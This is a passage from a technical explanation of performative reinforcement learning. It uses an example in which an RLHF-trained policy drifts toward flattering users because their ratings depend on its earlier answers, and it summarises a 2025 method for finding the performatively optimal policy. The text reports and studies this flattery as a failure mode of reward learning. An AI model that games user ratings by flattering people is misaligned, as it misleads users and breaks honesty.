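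An accurate reward model wouldn't prevent this. In every round, it would correctly predict that users, at their current level of trust, rate flattering answers slightly higher. A KL penalty helps only because it limits how far the policy moves toward those answers. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that is candid half the time, the stable policy is candid 27% of the time and earns 0.29. The problem arises only when users' ratings depend on the policy's past answers, so it doesn't arise with a frozen AI judge.

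Some algorithms search for the best policy instead of a stable one. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, try slightly different policies and compare the total reward each one earns. They use these comparisons to estimate the full gradient, including the effect of the environment's reaction. They prove that their method reaches the performative optimum in polynomial time if the regularization outweighs the environment's reaction. In the flattery example, each trial would have to last long enough for users' trust to change, or the comparison would again favor flattery.
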